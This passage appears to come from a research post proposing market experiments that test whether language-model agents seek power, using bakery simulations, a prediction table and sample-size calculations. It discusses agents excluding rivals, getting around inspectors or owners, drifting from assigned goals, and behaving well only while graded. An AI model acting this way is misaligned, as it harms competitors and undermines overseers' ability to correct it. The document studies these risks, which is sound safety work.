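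How reliably this works is uncertain. Samyani and Jozdien (2026), in *Beneficial Trait RL*, reproduced OpenAI's main results on one open model but got much weaker results on others. They suspect that their training data weren't good enough for the newer models, which also had less room to improve. Højmark and colleagues raise the more basic problem that training a model to behave well may only teach it what graders reward in particular situations. Good behavior learned this way might disappear when nobody is grading.

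Owners can also remove an agent's restraint. Hoscilowicz emphasizes that a malicious user can steer a model with an added sentence as easily as a careful user can. A company that is losing customers might instruct its pricing agent to defend its market share by any means. Antitrust law still applies to the company, but US law leaves so much room for undercutting weaker firms that an agent could do much to exclude competitors while obeying the law.

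People who expect power seeking to survive training don't need to claim that it always does. Tarsney describes a more modest argument that if agents seek power by default, developers will struggle to be very confident that they have trained the tendency out of a new agent before releasing it. He isn't sure how hard this will be. A market is a convenient place to find out, since an experimenter can train an agent not to exclude rivals, then keep raising the profit from exclusion to see whether the agent starts excluding them.

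### From competitors to people

The argument for extending these results to people is that a person can be an obstacle in much the same way as a rival. A competitor lowers a bakery's profit, and so does an inspector who can fine it or an owner who can overrule its pricing. An agent that removes the competitor to raise profit has the same kind of reason to get around the inspector.

Market power differs substantially from power in general, however. A monopolist needs customers who are free to spend money on its bread. Its power is also narrow, because it can raise the price of a loaf but can't stop people from eating rice. And market competition makes a rival bakery a legitimate target, but not an inspector. A model that has absorbed ordinary views about business could fight price wars aggressively and never consider bribing anyone.

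Thorstad's analysis of misalignment indicates how much more an agent would need to threaten humanity. He describes two ways its values could be wrong enough. It might care far too little about people losing power, or it might value its goal so much that enough progress towards it would outweigh any harm. An agent that seeks unlimited profit fits the second description. If it counts a harm as equivalent to losing a million, a chance to earn two million outweighs that harm. By contrast, for an agent whose goal is a fixed profit of 40,000, no opportunity is worth more than reaching that amount.

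The philosopher Joe Carlsmith's argument for existential risk, as Thorstad presents it, also depends on claims that market experiments cannot test. Among these are the claims that powerful agents will be feasible and attractive to build, that aligned agents will be much harder to build than ones that only look aligned, and that power-seeking will scale up until humanity has lost control entirely. Market experiments bear mostly on one of his six claims, that some misaligned systems will seek power, and only on a mild form of it.

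Power on a different scale could also change behavior in either direction. Tarsney expects convergence to be most predictive for agents that might obtain near-absolute power, which a vending-machine business does not offer. The agent running the business may have shown restraint only because little was at stake.

### A better experiment

An experiment could test several of these premises together by varying three things in a simulated town with two bakeries, one run by a language model and the other by a fixed program.

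The first variable is the agent's final goal, which is profit, the number of loaves delivered, customer satisfaction, or a fixed profit target that it can easily reach without a price war. The second is whether driving the rival out is profitable. In one version the rival's premises stay empty after it closes, and in the other a new baker takes them over within weeks. The third is whether the rival's survival depends on the agent. In half the runs, an outside investor covers all the rival's losses and the agent knows this. This condition applies the rival-viability test directly.

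Exclusion means the same thing under each goal only if it serves that goal. The experimenter can check this beforehand with two scripted bakeries, one that always starts a price war and one that never does. If the aggressive script doesn't deliver more loaves when the premises stay empty, the experimenter needs to adjust the market before testing an agent whose goal is to deliver loaves, such as by letting the agent spend its profits on extra deliveries or better ingredients. With the fixed target, the aggressive script should do no better than the peaceful one.

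The experiment should record whether the agent starts a price war that sets back its own goal in the short run. Counting rivals' closures wouldn't work, because a rival with an investor never closes. The table shows how often different kinds of agent should start such a price war.

| Kind of agent | Profit goal, exclusion pays | Delivery or satisfaction goal, exclusion pays | Target within easy reach | New baker replaces the rival | Investor protects the rival |
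|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Excludes rivals whenever this serves its goal | Often | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Excludes rivals only for profit | Often | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |
| Wants its rival gone for its own sake | Often | Often | Often | Often | Rarely |
| Cuts prices by habit, imitation or mistake | Often | Often | Often | Often | Often |
| Has values that rule out exclusion | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely | Rarely |

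Instrumental convergence predicts the pattern in the first row. Profit experiments alone can't distinguish this pattern from the one in the second row, because the two differ only when the agent has a goal other than profit. An agent that can't work out how to exclude a rival would also produce the pattern in the last row, so the experimenter should check that the agent can predict the results of a price war when asked.

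An agent might also abandon the goal it was given. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents*, gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue competing ones. The best agent kept to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens, but all the models drifted to some extent. If an agent told to deliver loaves gradually started pursuing profit, its price wars would look like evidence of instrumental convergence. To detect this drift, the experimenter could sometimes let the agent choose between more money and more deliveries when neither option affects the rival. The instructions should also not reward profit relative to competitors or threaten the loser with shutdown.

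The number of runs depends on how large a difference the experimenter wants to detect. Suppose agents start price wars in 20 per cent of runs in one condition and 50 per cent in another. To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting this difference at the 5 per cent significance level, each condition needs

n = [1.96√(2 × 0.35 × 0.65) + 0.84√(0.2 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.5)]² / (0.5 − 0.2)² ≈ 38.5

or about 39 runs. Here 0.35 is the average of the two rates, and 1.96 and 0.84 are the standard values for 5 per cent significance and 80 per cent power. Fisher's exact test, which is more cautious, would need about 45. Four goals, two versions of the premises and two versions of the rival's funding make 16 conditions, or 624 runs at 39 each. By comparison, Andon Labs' reports on the Arena cover only a handful of games for each model.

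A test of convergence must compare how much making exclusion profitable changes the rate of exclusion under different goals. For example, profitability might raise the rate from 20 to 50 per cent for agents that want profit and leave it at 20 per cent for agents that want satisfied customers. Detecting that difference takes about 64 runs per condition, or 1,024 in all. These runs would all use a single model, so a claim about a wide range of agents would require repeating the experiment with models from several developers.

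A follow-up could test whether the habit carries over to tasks outside markets. The experimenter would train some copies of a model in markets where exclusion is profitable and others in markets where it isn't, then give both a task without prices, such as sharing a limited supply of computing time with another agent. Varying the number of different markets while keeping total training the same would also test the prediction about varied training. This follow-up would be far more expensive, because thirty-nine games played by one trained copy are evidence only about that copy. Measuring the effect of the training itself would require about 39 separately trained copies for each condition.
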